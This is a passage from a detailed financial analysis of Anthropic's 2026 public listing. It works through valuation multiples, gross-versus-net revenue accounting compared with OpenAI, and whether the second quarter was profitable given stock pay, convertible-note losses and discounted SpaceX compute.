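The 10% limit also restricts how much Claude the investors could have bought for their own use. Together, Amazon and Google could have supplied at most a fifth of revenue over the nine months. Even if they supplied a full fifth of second-quarter revenue, which seems unlikely, the remaining $9.2 billion would be nearly twice Anthropic's first-quarter revenue. For comparison, OpenAI reportedly received about 9% of its 2025 revenue from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank.

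Other investors buy Claude too. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, describes his company as an early investor in Anthropic and a customer. Start-ups are harder to classify. They are outside customers by any ordinary definition, but they may be paying for Claude with money from investors who are excited about AI. If investors lost interest in AI, start-ups could have to cut their spending just as Anthropic found it harder to raise money.

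There is good evidence that outsiders supplied most of the revenue, but weaker evidence on whether Anthropic could have earned as much without the loop. Anthropic needed computers to produce the tokens it sold, and its largest suppliers were also paying for some of its growth. Baker adds that investments by such established companies made others more willing to invest. Any discount on the computing would also have made the second quarter's profit look better.

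PitchBook warns that if Amazon or Google scaled back its commitment after the listing, Anthropic could lose both revenue and investment. Amazon has less reason to favour Claude now that it sells OpenAI's models through the same cloud service. But in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing.

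Baker's objection may matter more to Amazon's shareholders, although Anthropic's effect on AWS is easy to overstate. Anthropic's commitment averages $11 billion a year, or about 6% of AWS's current annualised sales of $184 billion. The share could be higher, because the commitment is a minimum. The effect on Amazon's reported profit was much larger.

### What the share price required

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The offering raised about $81 billion, with about $79 billion going to the company and $2 billion to existing shareholders. It valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in the May funding round. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, so demand was stronger than it had expected. The valuation was still well below the $2 trillion reported in the summer.

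Anthropic was also raising $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) lists Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers. All three supply Anthropic with chips or cloud services, directly or through other companies, so the listing brought in public investors but did not end the circular financing.

At the offer price, investors were paying about $32 for every dollar of annualised second-quarter revenue, which was $46.2 billion. Gerut provides a way to calculate the profit a valuation would require. In August, companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, were trading at about 34 times their past year's earnings and 25 times the earnings analysts expected. Dividing Anthropic's value by those multiples gives the yearly profit it would need for its price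 to be in line with theirs.

| Price | Value of the company | Multiple of annualised second-quarter revenue | Yearly profit needed at 34 times earnings | Yearly profit needed at 25 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May funding round | $965 billion | 21 | $28 billion | $39 billion |
| Offer price, $83 | $1.5 trillion | 32 | $44 billion | $60 billion |
| Opening trade, $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | 43 | $59 billion | $80 billion |
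| Close on 3 December, about $121 | $2.2 trillion | 48 | $65 billion | $88 billion |

Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit was $3.9 billion at an annual rate. To justify even the offer price at an ordinary multiple, the company would need more than 11 times that amount in after-tax profit.

That comparison is unfair to a company growing this fast, because investors normally pay a higher multiple for growth. Using third-quarter revenue lowers the $32 per dollar to $22. But investors also want a return while they wait for that growth. If they want 10% a year and Anthropic takes five years to become an ordinary large company, it must be worth about $2.4 trillion by then. At the same multiples, it would need a yearly profit of $71 billion to $97 billion.

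Anthropic's valuation looks most exposed on how much of its revenue the company can eventually keep as profit. Alphabet keeps about 33 cents of each dollar as net income. If Anthropic did as well, it could earn $44 billion on revenue of $135 billion, about twice its annualised third-quarter revenue. At the second quarter's operating margin of 8.4%, it would need revenue of about $523 billion to earn the same amount, more than Alphabet's $403 billion. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing as it has, it could reach $135 billion fairly soon, but nothing in its results so far shows that it can keep a third of that as profit.

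Estimates of Anthropic's worth differ enormously. The research firm New Constructs said in October that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, only slightly more than the cash it held in June. That would leave almost no value for a business with thousands of large customers, unless the business is going to use up much of the cash. The $6 trillion that SemiAnalysis considers possible is more than 40 times as high, though it is a future value rather than a present one. A single quarter's accounts can't do much to narrow a range that wide.

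### Trading since the listing

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives a closing price of $97.17, so anyone who bought at the opening trade had lost 13% by the close. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) notes that US share indexes reached seven-month lows that day, so part of the fall may have had little to do with Anthropic.

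The following week the price fell as low as $73.85, below the offer price. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares recovered on 30 November, rising about 16% in a day. On 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market's opening, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. That was 5.45% below the previous day's close, which must have been about $121.

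Fisher's advice to wait looked right for about a week. Someone who bought at the opening trade could soon have paid a third less by waiting. But by 3 December that buyer was ahead, and anyone who got shares at the offer price was up about 46%. Neither the early fall nor the later gain settles whether the shares were overpriced, because Fisher was talking about what tends to happen long after a listing.

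The swings are a reason not to judge the second quarter by the share price. Anthropic's market value rose by roughly $850 billion between the low and the close on 3 December, and the company published no new quarterly accounts in that time.

On 21 December Anthropic will join the Nasdaq 100, and funds that track the index will have to buy its shares at the market price. In *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial*, Gibson (2026) reports a warning from Nigel Green, chief executive of the financial advisory firm deVere Group, that the listing would pass the risks of circular financing to ordinary investors. Many of them will soon own Anthropic shares through a pension or savings plan without having decided to buy them.

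## How the revenue is counted, and whether Anthropic passed OpenAI

Anthropic appeared to overtake OpenAI in the second quarter, with revenue of $11.555 billion against OpenAI's roughly $6.7 billion. But the two companies count some of their sales differently, and OpenAI has complained since April that Anthropic's method overstates its revenue. The complaint is worth checking because nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud companies' marketplaces.

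### A $100 sale through a cloud company

Suppose a bank pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's marketplace. Amazon keeps $20 and Anthropic gets $80. Under gross reporting, Anthropic records revenue of $100 and an expense of $20. Under net reporting, it records revenue of $80.

The table adds two invented costs, $30 for the computing that serves the bank and $40 for everything else.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
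|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Computing to serve the bank | −$30 | −$30 |
| Gross profit | $70 (70% of revenue) | $50 (62.5%) |
| Amazon's fee | −$20 | none |
| Other costs | −$40 | −$40 |
| Operating profit | $10 (10%) | $10 (12.5%) |

Anthropic makes $10 either way, but gross reporting raises revenue by a quarter, so the operating margin is lower. The gross margin is higher because gross profit is calculated before selling costs, and the table counts Amazon's fee as a selling cost, as Anthropic does.

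US accounting rules, known as GAAP, determine which method a company must use, based on who controls the service before the customer receives it. If Anthropic controls it, Anthropic is the "principal", Amazon is its sales agent, and Anthropic's revenue is the full $100. If Amazon controls it, Amazon is in effect buying from Anthropic and reselling, and Anthropic's revenue is the $80 that Amazon pays. Similarly, a baker who sells through a delivery app at the baker's own price is selling to the person who eats the bread, while a baker who supplies a supermarket is selling to the supermarket.

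The rules list three signs of control: having the main responsibility for delivering what the customer bought, bearing the risk of unsold stock, and setting the price. AI companies don't hold stocks of unsold tokens, so for them the argument is mostly about responsibility and price. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different answers, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the SEC (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

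### What Anthropic records

Anthropic reports marketplace sales gross, recording the full value of the contracts as revenue on the grounds that it sets the prices and delivers the service. It records the cloud companies' cut as an operating expense, under sales, marketing and partner costs. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙, summarises these findings from a confidential draft of the S-1 that Reuters obtained in September. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes the same treatment for sales through Microsoft.

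Amazon and Google collect much of the money for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and 60% of that was due to arrive through the two cloud companies. This doesn't count against Anthropic, because collecting payment is not one of the three signs of control.

Outsiders may be able to judge the reasoning once the SEC publishes its correspondence with Anthropic after the listing. The SEC usually publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which means mid-December at the earliest.

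In 2025 Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon's and Google's marketplaces, 47% of its revenue. Reuters calculated that it paid the two companies about $351 million for this, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. Net reporting would have subtracted only that payment, cutting the year's revenue by 7.7%. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a similar estimate in September, a reduction of 6% to 10%.

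Subtracting 6% to 10% from second-quarter revenue leaves $10.4 billion to $10.9 billion. The fee could have risen since 2025, but 48% of first-half revenue came through the marketplaces, so even the 10% estimate implies a fee of only about 21 cents per dollar of those sales.

Gross reporting also explains very little of Anthropic's growth. The marketplaces' share of revenue rose from 32% in 2024 to 47% in 2025, then barely moved in the first half of 2026. If the fee and the share stay roughly constant, net revenue grows at about the same pace as gross revenue. Anthropic would have reported a roughly 14-fold increase by either method.

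### OpenAI's complaint

OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, made the accusation in an April memo to staff, which The Verge published. Gizmodo quotes her claim that Anthropic uses "accounting treatment that makes revenue look bigger than it is". According to Fortune (2026), the memo put the excess at about $8 billion. Anthropic's run rate was then a little over $30 billion, so she was attributing more than a quarter of it to accounting.

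The figures in the S-1 don't support an $8 billion overstatement. If 48% of a $30 billion run rate, or $14.4 billion, came through the marketplaces, the cloud companies would have had to keep 56 cents of every dollar for the overstatement to be that large. At 16 cents, it would have been about $2.3 billion. Dresser's team had no access to Anthropic's contracts and must have guessed at the fee. It was also competing with Anthropic for the same customers and some of the same investors.

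In June, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors and employees that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. This vaguer claim was defensible by then, since 6% to 10% of a $47 billion run rate is $2.8 billion to $4.7 billion. Whether "inflated" is fair depends on the control test. Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting standards and reported revenue gross because it was the principal.

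OpenAI uses net reporting for at least some partner sales, meaning it records only its own share when a customer buys its models through a partner such as Microsoft. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, says both OpenAI and Anthropic comply with GAAP.

### Fitting the run rates to the quarter

Anthropic counts partner sales in full in both its run rates and its revenue, so the two should agree, and they roughly do. The table divides the run rates reported in April and May by twelve to get monthly revenue. The June figure is the remainder of the quarter's total.

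| Month | Annual pace | Revenue in the month |
|---|---|---|
| April | $30 billion | $2.5 billion |
| May | $47 billion | $3.9 billion |
| June (the remainder) | $62 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Second quarter | | $11.555 billion |

A pace of $62 billion in June is close to the $65 billion reported for July, so the quarterly figure and the run rates are roughly consistent. A June pace of $40 billion or $90 billion would have suggested a discrepancy between them.

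This calculation wrongly treats figures from particular dates as monthly averages. Anthropic's run rate is based on about the previous four weeks, so a figure reported in early April mostly describes March. Using the $9 billion run rate from the end of 2025 for January and $14 billion for February leaves about $2.8 billion of first-quarter revenue for March, an annual pace of nearly $34 billion. April's pace was therefore probably well above $30 billion. If it averaged $38 billion, June revenue needed to be only $4.5 billion, an annual pace of $54 billion. That pace could still plausibly have risen to $65 billion in July.

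The fit is too imprecise to test whether revenue was counted gross or net, because a 6% to 10% difference between the two would be smaller than the uncertainty about April.

### The second quarter, like for like

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) takes its figure of $6.7 billion for OpenAI's second-quarter revenue from a Wall Street Journal report on what the company told investors. That was 18% more than the $5.7 billion of the first quarter. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so these numbers are less certain than Anthropic's, but the Journal and, later, Bloomberg reported the same second-quarter figure from their own sources.

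OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in the first quarter, $5.7 billion to $4.7 billion. Anthropic passed it in the second quarter, at least on the reported figures.

To compare the companies on the same basis, one can either subtract partners' fees from Anthropic's revenue or add partners' shares to OpenAI's. The second is harder because OpenAI doesn't publish those shares, but it has given investors one grossed-up number. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, it emerged that the run rate was $50 billion by OpenAI's normal method. Sources told Mills that the $70 billion had been an attempt to show investors what OpenAI would look like under Anthropic's accounting. OpenAI's grossed-up revenue was about 40% higher than its ordinary revenue.

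The next table applies that 40% to OpenAI's quarterly revenue, and the 6% to 10% reduction to Anthropic's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, as reported | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Second quarter, both net | $6.7 billion | $10.4–10.9 billion | $3.7–4.2 billion |
| Second quarter, both gross | $9.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
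| Third quarter, as reported | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Third quarter, both net | $10.0 billion | $15.3–15.9 billion | $5.3–5.9 billion |
| Third quarter, both gross | $14.0 billion | $17.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter, whether both companies count revenue gross or net. Only an implausibly large accounting difference would reverse the result. On a net basis, the cloud companies would have had to keep about 88 cents of every dollar that customers spent on Claude through the marketplaces. On a gross basis, OpenAI's revenue would have had to rise by 72% rather than 40%.

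The 40% figure is from September, and it probably overstates the adjustment for the second quarter. OpenAI's business sales doubled between the second quarter and the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), relaying reports by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. Business customers are the most likely to buy through a cloud company. Partner sales were therefore probably a smaller share of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter than in September, and Anthropic's gross lead was probably larger than $2.2 billion.

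The adjustment is much bigger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, probably because OpenAI's partners keep far more of each sale. Business customers supply about half of OpenAI's revenue, or $25 billion a year at September's pace. If the $20 billion added by the adjustment is all business sales through partners, those customers were spending $45 billion a year. The partners would have been keeping 44 cents of each dollar even if they handled every business sale, and 62 cents if only half of OpenAI's business revenue came through them.

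A partner that keeps that much looks more like a company selling its own product, built on OpenAI's model, than a sales agent. In that case, OpenAI may be right to report net and Anthropic gross, because their contracts differ. It would also mean that the $70 billion figure included money that OpenAI could not have recorded as revenue under the accounting rules.

The net comparison is therefore the better guide to which company earns more, since it counts only the money each one keeps. The gross comparison estimates how much customers spend on each company's models, regardless of who keeps the money, and by that measure the two companies were much closer.

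Operating profits and losses are easier to compare than revenue, because the choice between gross and net doesn't affect them. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Q2 revenue rose 18% sequentially to $6.7 billion*, while Anthropic made a small operating profit. Some later reports give OpenAI's loss for the quarter as $10.1 billion. That appears to be the adjusted figure, since it matches the adjusted margin of −150% in the same reports.

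### OpenAI's autumn

OpenAI's revenue recovered in the third quarter, reaching $10 billion for the first time, almost 50% more than in the second quarter and about 2.6 times the figure a year earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents that automate work. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47%, so the two companies grew at about the same rate that quarter. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss widened to $10.9 billion, though it shrank relative to sales.

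By the same arithmetic used for Anthropic, only the $50 billion figure of OpenAI's two September run rates is comparable with the revenue it reported. At $50 billion a year, September brought in about $4.2 billion of the third quarter's roughly $10 billion, leaving $5.8 billion for July and August. That is $2.9 billion a month, up from an average of $2.2 billion in the second quarter, which is consistent with accelerating growth. At $70 billion a year, September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, and July and August would have averaged $2.1 billion, less than the second-quarter average.

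The $70 billion is still useful for comparing the two companies in September. Anthropic's July pace of $65 billion a year accounts for about $5.4 billion of its third-quarter revenue, and the rest implies an average pace of $69 billion in August and September. Customers were therefore probably spending about as much on OpenAI's models in September as on Anthropic's. Quarterly totals don't show this because OpenAI started the summer so far behind. The run rates reported in early September, $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, didn't show it either.

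OpenAI hasn't kept up that pace. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. If December is no better, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, still a quarter more than in the third quarter because September was the strongest month of the summer.

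Anthropic's run rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October. After partners' fees, that was $73 billion to $76 billion, about 50% more than OpenAI's $50 billion. If OpenAI's grossed-up figure also stayed at about $70 billion, Anthropic was about $11 billion ahead on that basis. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027, so investors may have to wait months for a prospectus that shows how much of its revenue comes through Microsoft and how much Microsoft keeps.

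## Whether the quarter was profitable

Readers of the filings disagreed about whether the second quarter was profitable, a question that the dispute over partner sales doesn't affect. Mowshowitz listed "Anthropic is profitable" among his main points. A few days later, the Associated Press described profit as "still elusive" in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz was looking mainly at cash, and the Associated Press at net income.

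Measured by operating income, only the second quarter was profitable. The table gives the main measures in billions of dollars. Most of the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | First half | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute | −3.4 | −5.6 | −9.0 | −9.8 |
| Other operating costs | −3.0 | −5.0 | −8.0 | −7.7 |
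| Operating income | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Costs added back | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Adjusted operating income | −0.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted margin | −12% | 19% | 10% | 15% |
| Net loss | | | −80.7 | −23.3 |
| Cash from operations | | | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 55 cents | 58 cents |

Anthropic rounds its adjusted margins to whole percentages, so the adjusted quarterly figures could be off by up to $85 million, which is too little to turn any profit into a loss or any loss into a profit.

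In the table, operating income falls by $1.5 billion from the second quarter to the third, while adjusted operating income rises by about $300 million. The difference comes from the costs that Anthropic adds back to calculate the adjusted figure.

### What Anthropic adds back

The two costs that Anthropic adds back, stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, came to $2.3 billion in the first half. Nearly all of that was probably stock-based pay. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, puts stock-based pay at about $2.2 billion.

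Paying an employee $100,000 in shares uses none of the company's cash. But the employee would presumably have wanted more salary without the shares, and the other shareholders end up owning a slightly smaller part of the company. If Anthropic had paid the second quarter's $1.2 billion in stock compensation in cash instead, its operating income would still have been $974 million, but it could not have reported an adjusted profit of $2.2 billion, which excludes stock compensation.

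At the second quarter's pace, Anthropic was recording nearly $5 billion of stock-based pay a year. That was about 0.5% of its May valuation, but it probably understates the dilution of other shareholders. Under US accounting rules, companies generally value share awards on the day they grant them, then spread that amount over the years the employee has to stay. A company that grants someone $400,000 of shares over four years records an expense of $100,000 a year, even if the shares have since risen tenfold.

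In the third quarter, Anthropic also had about $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity, which it named as one of the two main reasons for that quarter's operating loss. Before the figures came out, Azhar (2026) had suggested in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that payments to the company's foundation might cause a marginal loss.

Without the donation matching, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8.5% of revenue, close to the second quarter's 8.4%. Compute costs rose by ten cents per dollar of revenue, while other costs, excluding the donations, fell by the same amount.

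Whether to exclude the donations is a judgement call. The charge was large, irregular and unrelated to serving customers, so an investor who wants to know whether Anthropic sells Claude for more than it costs to provide can reasonably ignore it. But Anthropic chose to offer the matching, which benefits its staff's chosen causes at the other shareholders' expense, and it may do so again. Someone valuing the shares should therefore allow for more such charges, though one quarter is a poor guide to their size.

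The adjusted figures have also changed. Mowshowitz cites an October Bloomberg report that put the third-quarter adjusted margin at 11%, or about $1.8 billion on revenue of $16.8 billion. The margin Anthropic filed in November works out to $2.5 billion, and the extra revenue accounts for less than a quarter of the difference. The October figure was probably preliminary, but the $700 million change is larger than the quarter's operating loss.

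### Why the net loss was so large

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, five times its revenue. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

A rising valuation can make such a loss many times larger than the original loan. Suppose a lender puts $1 billion into notes that it can exchange for 1% of a company worth $100 billion. Investors later value the company at $965 billion. The lender can now exchange its notes for shares worth $9.65 billion, so the company raises the recorded value of the notes from $1 billion to $9.65 billion and records a loss of $8.65 billion. It will probably never pay that in cash, since the lender would rather have the shares. If investors had lost confidence in the company instead, it could have recorded a gain.

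According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic had another $8.8 billion of expense from revaluing its note purchase agreements, under which investors buy notes from it. The two revaluations and the operating loss add up to nearly $82 billion. That is about $1.1 billion more than the net loss, so Anthropic must have had that much other income, probably mostly interest on its cash. Without the two revaluations, the half-year's net loss would be a net profit of roughly $400 million.

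Parekh also cites The Information's estimate of an $8.4 billion loss excluding the notes. That estimate leaves out the $72.4 billion charge but includes the $8.8 billion charge, which is the same kind.

Most of the half-year loss probably fell in the second quarter, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. Anthropic therefore very likely had its largest net loss in the same quarter as its highest operating income. Fast sales growth contributed to both, because it also helped raise the valuation. In the third quarter, the change in the value of the notes accounted for about $22 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss.

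The same thing had happened in the first nine months of 2025, when Anthropic lost $25.1 billion on revenue of only $2.5 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). OpenAI similarly had roughly $40 billion of charges between its operating loss and its net loss, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Mowshowitz argues that investors can ignore the loss because the notes are effectively shares already. He is right that the loss doesn't reflect Anthropic's ability to pay its bills. The notes did cost the other shareholders something, since Amazon will receive shares worth far more than the $8 billion it lent. But Anthropic agreed to that exchange between 2023 and 2025, when it needed the money and few people expected a valuation near $1 trillion. The 2026 charge measures how much Amazon gained from the deal and is almost useless for judging the second quarter.

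### Cash

Anthropic did well when measured by cash flow, which excludes paper losses. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, its operations generated $3.93 billion in the first half of the year, and it spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, leaving about $3.45 billion of free cash flow. In the same period a year earlier, its operations used $1.5 billion. Operating cash flow for the first nine months was $6.6 billion, which implies about $2.7 billion in the third quarter, when Anthropic reported an operating loss.

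Some of this cash was interest rather than money from selling Claude. Under US accounting rules, interest received counts toward operating cash flow but not operating income. If Anthropic earned 3.5% a year on the $131.7 billion it held at the end of June, it received about $1.15 billion of interest in the third quarter, more than two-fifths of its operating cash flow.

Cash from operations in the first half was $2.3 billion higher than adjusted operating income. Interest could explain about half of the difference. The rest probably came from ordinary timing differences between recording a sale or a bill and receiving or paying the money. A fast-growing company that collects annual subscriptions in advance and pays its suppliers later can take in a lot of cash, but the effect shrinks when growth slows. In the third quarter, cash flow was only slightly higher than adjusted operating income.

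Even after paying interest, Anthropic probably took in more cash than it spent on running the business in both periods. This counts in its favour, because many critics had assumed it was using investors' money to sell Claude below cost. It is weaker evidence about later years, because Anthropic plans to buy more of its own chips, and operating cash flow leaves out capital spending such as chip purchases.

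### What compute cost

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, and the second quarter was profitable mainly because spending on it grew much more slowly than revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, as Parekh notes. By the last quarter of that year, it was spending a little under $1.50. The figure fell to 72 cents in the first quarter of 2026 and 48 cents in the second, then rose to 58 cents in the third.

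Anthropic reports the inverse, revenue divided by compute cost, as "compute efficiency". In the second quarter it was 2.08, or $2.08 of revenue for every dollar of compute cost. That cost includes training and research as well as serving customers, so the ratio can improve because Claude has become cheaper to run, Anthropic has charged more, or revenue has grown faster than the research budget.

From the first quarter to the second, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its compute costs rose by $2.1 billion, or 31 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs rose by $4.3 billion, or 79 cents for each extra dollar. If compute costs kept rising at that rate relative to revenue, Anthropic would find it hard to become very profitable.

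In May, Anthropic projected that it would spend 56 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, which implied a second-quarter compute bill of $6.1 billion. The actual bill was about $550 million lower, even though sales were higher than projected. The lower bill and higher sales together improved the result by $1.2 billion compared with the projection.

Operating income beat the forecast by much less than that, so other costs must have been about $800 million above plan, or about $400 million below it if the forecast was for adjusted profit. Either way, Anthropic did much better on compute than it expected about a month before the quarter ended.

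Augment Pulse notes that Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, had attributed the projected profit to favourable accounting for compute. His suspicion is worth examining because one of Anthropic's largest new suppliers charged it less than full price for two months of the quarter.

### The SpaceX rate in May and June

SpaceX owns two large clusters of AI chips, Colossus and Colossus II. Under a contract SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use them until May 2029, and either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. SpaceX charged a lower rate in May and June.

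Those two months would have cost $2.5 billion at the full rate, so the lower rate could not have saved Anthropic more than that. The next table shows what the second-quarter results would have been if Anthropic had paid in full, for several possible discounts.

| Average discount in May and June | Saving | Operating income at the full rate | Adjusted operating income at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
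| 20% | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 39% | $1.0 billion | about zero | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | $1.25 billion | −$0.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 75% | $1.9 billion | −$0.9 billion | $0.3 billion |

A discount of 39% would therefore account for the whole operating profit, but it would take one of about 88% to account for the whole adjusted profit.

The total compute bill gives a rough idea of where in this range the true figure is. The bill rose by $2.1 billion between the first quarter and the second, which is less than two months of SpaceX compute would have cost at the full rate. If Anthropic's spending with its other suppliers stayed the same, it paid SpaceX about $2.1 billion and saved $400 million. But its sales more than doubled, so it probably spent more with the others too. If that spending grew by 20%, Anthropic paid SpaceX closer to $1.5 billion and saved about $1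 billion, roughly the same as the quarter's operating profit.

This estimate depends on a guess about the other suppliers. SpaceX may also have charged less because it was still bringing the machines into service. In that case Anthropic paid less because it got less computing capacity, and calling the difference a discount would be misleading.

The other complication is how Anthropic recorded the cost. Under an ordinary lease, accounting rules usually require the customer to spread the total cost evenly over the term, whatever it pays each month. Suppose SpaceX charged half price for two months. That would reduce the three-year total from $45 billion to $43.75 billion, and the recorded cost by about $35 million a month. The second quarter would then have gained only about $70 million, and the lower rate would explain very little of the profit. The 90-day exit clause, however, may shorten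 the period over which Anthropic has to spread the cost. Spreading it evenly over three years would also have added $2.4 billion for the two months, more than the whole rise in Anthropic's compute bill, so it seems more likely that the second quarter recorded a lower cost.

Zitron's objection therefore casts some doubt on the operating profit, which was small enough that losing one supplier's introductory terms could have erased it. It casts less doubt on the broader improvement, because adding $1 billion to the second quarter's compute bill would raise it from 48 cents per dollar of revenue to 57 cents, still well below the first quarter's 72 cents.

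### Short-term compute in the third quarter

Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter loss came mainly from the donation matching and $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, Rijo reports. A supplier that rents out machines for a few months risks having them idle afterwards, so it charges more, especially when many AI companies are short of capacity.

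The $5 billion is the whole cost of the short-term compute, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Only the amount above the long-term price was extra. A premium of just 13% would have added about $570 million, almost exactly Anthropic's operating loss. If the premium was 50%, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.1 billion.

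Either cause alone was therefore probably large enough to turn a profit into a loss. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) attributes the fall in the adjusted margin largely to the short-term compute. That fits the arithmetic, because the adjusted margin excludes the donations.

The premium may be temporary, because Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its own dedicated data centres open. But to avoid the premium in the third quarter, it would have had to sign long contracts before it knew how much compute customers would want, and it would have owed the money even if they had wanted less.

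The second quarter's cheap compute and the third quarter's expensive compute may have been largely the same machines, supplied by SpaceX at two prices. The SpaceX contract runs for three years, but Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, so the company may count it as a short-term commitment. Three months at the full rate cost $3.75 billion, which would be three-quarters of the $5 billion. However, the $5 billion could equally have gone to other suppliers.

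If compute had cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, as in the third, Anthropic would have spent about $1.2 billion more and made an operating loss of roughly $200 million, though it would still have had an adjusted profit of about $1 billion. The $1.2 billion shouldn't be added to the SpaceX estimate, because the third quarter's 58 cents already includes SpaceX's full rate.

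Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter under accounting rules, but it could not have counted on repeating it at the compute prices it paid over the summer. The adjusted profit remains positive after every plausible correction for compute prices, though it depends on excluding the expense of stock-based pay.

### Whether the profit includes the cost of training

The press has reported much larger margins than 8% or 19%. Reports in September gave Anthropic a margin of roughly 80%, excluding the cost of training models. An October headline gave 85% (Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*). Readers who have seen these numbers might wonder whether Anthropic's adjusted operating income also excludes training costs.

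Anthropic's adjusted profit does not leave out the cost of training. According to Sacra, the company adds back only stock-based pay and charitable contributions, which came to $1.2 billion in the second quarter. Adding back training costs would have made a far bigger difference. Anthropic also could not have kept much training out of its expenses by treating it as a long-term asset, as companies do with buildings, because its capital spending for the whole first half was $482 million, while compute cost about $9 billion.

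The 80% and 85% margins can't include all of Anthropic's compute, because compute took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. A margin of 80% to 85% leaves 15 to 20 cents for the cost of serving customers. On second-quarter revenue, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $5.6 billion compute bill. The remaining $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion would have gone on training, research and anything else the margin leaves out, perhaps including the cost of serving free users. These are loose estimates, because the reported margins may apply to other periods or count other costs.

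The higher margins instead indicate whether Anthropic gains or loses money when a customer asks Claude to do one more job. Critics have often claimed that AI companies lose money on each job, in which case growth would increase their losses. At a margin of 80%, a job that costs the customer $3 costs Anthropic about 60 cents to run. The remaining $2.40 helps pay for everything else, including the next model.

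### Amodei's case for judging each model separately

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that ordinary accounts make a healthy AI company look like it is failing. In a 2025 interview with John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, he gave a simplified example of a company that trains a model for $100 million in 2023. In 2024 that model brings in $200 million, and the company spends $1 billion training a better one. In 2025 the better model brings in $2 billion, and the company spends $10 billion on the next.

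| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
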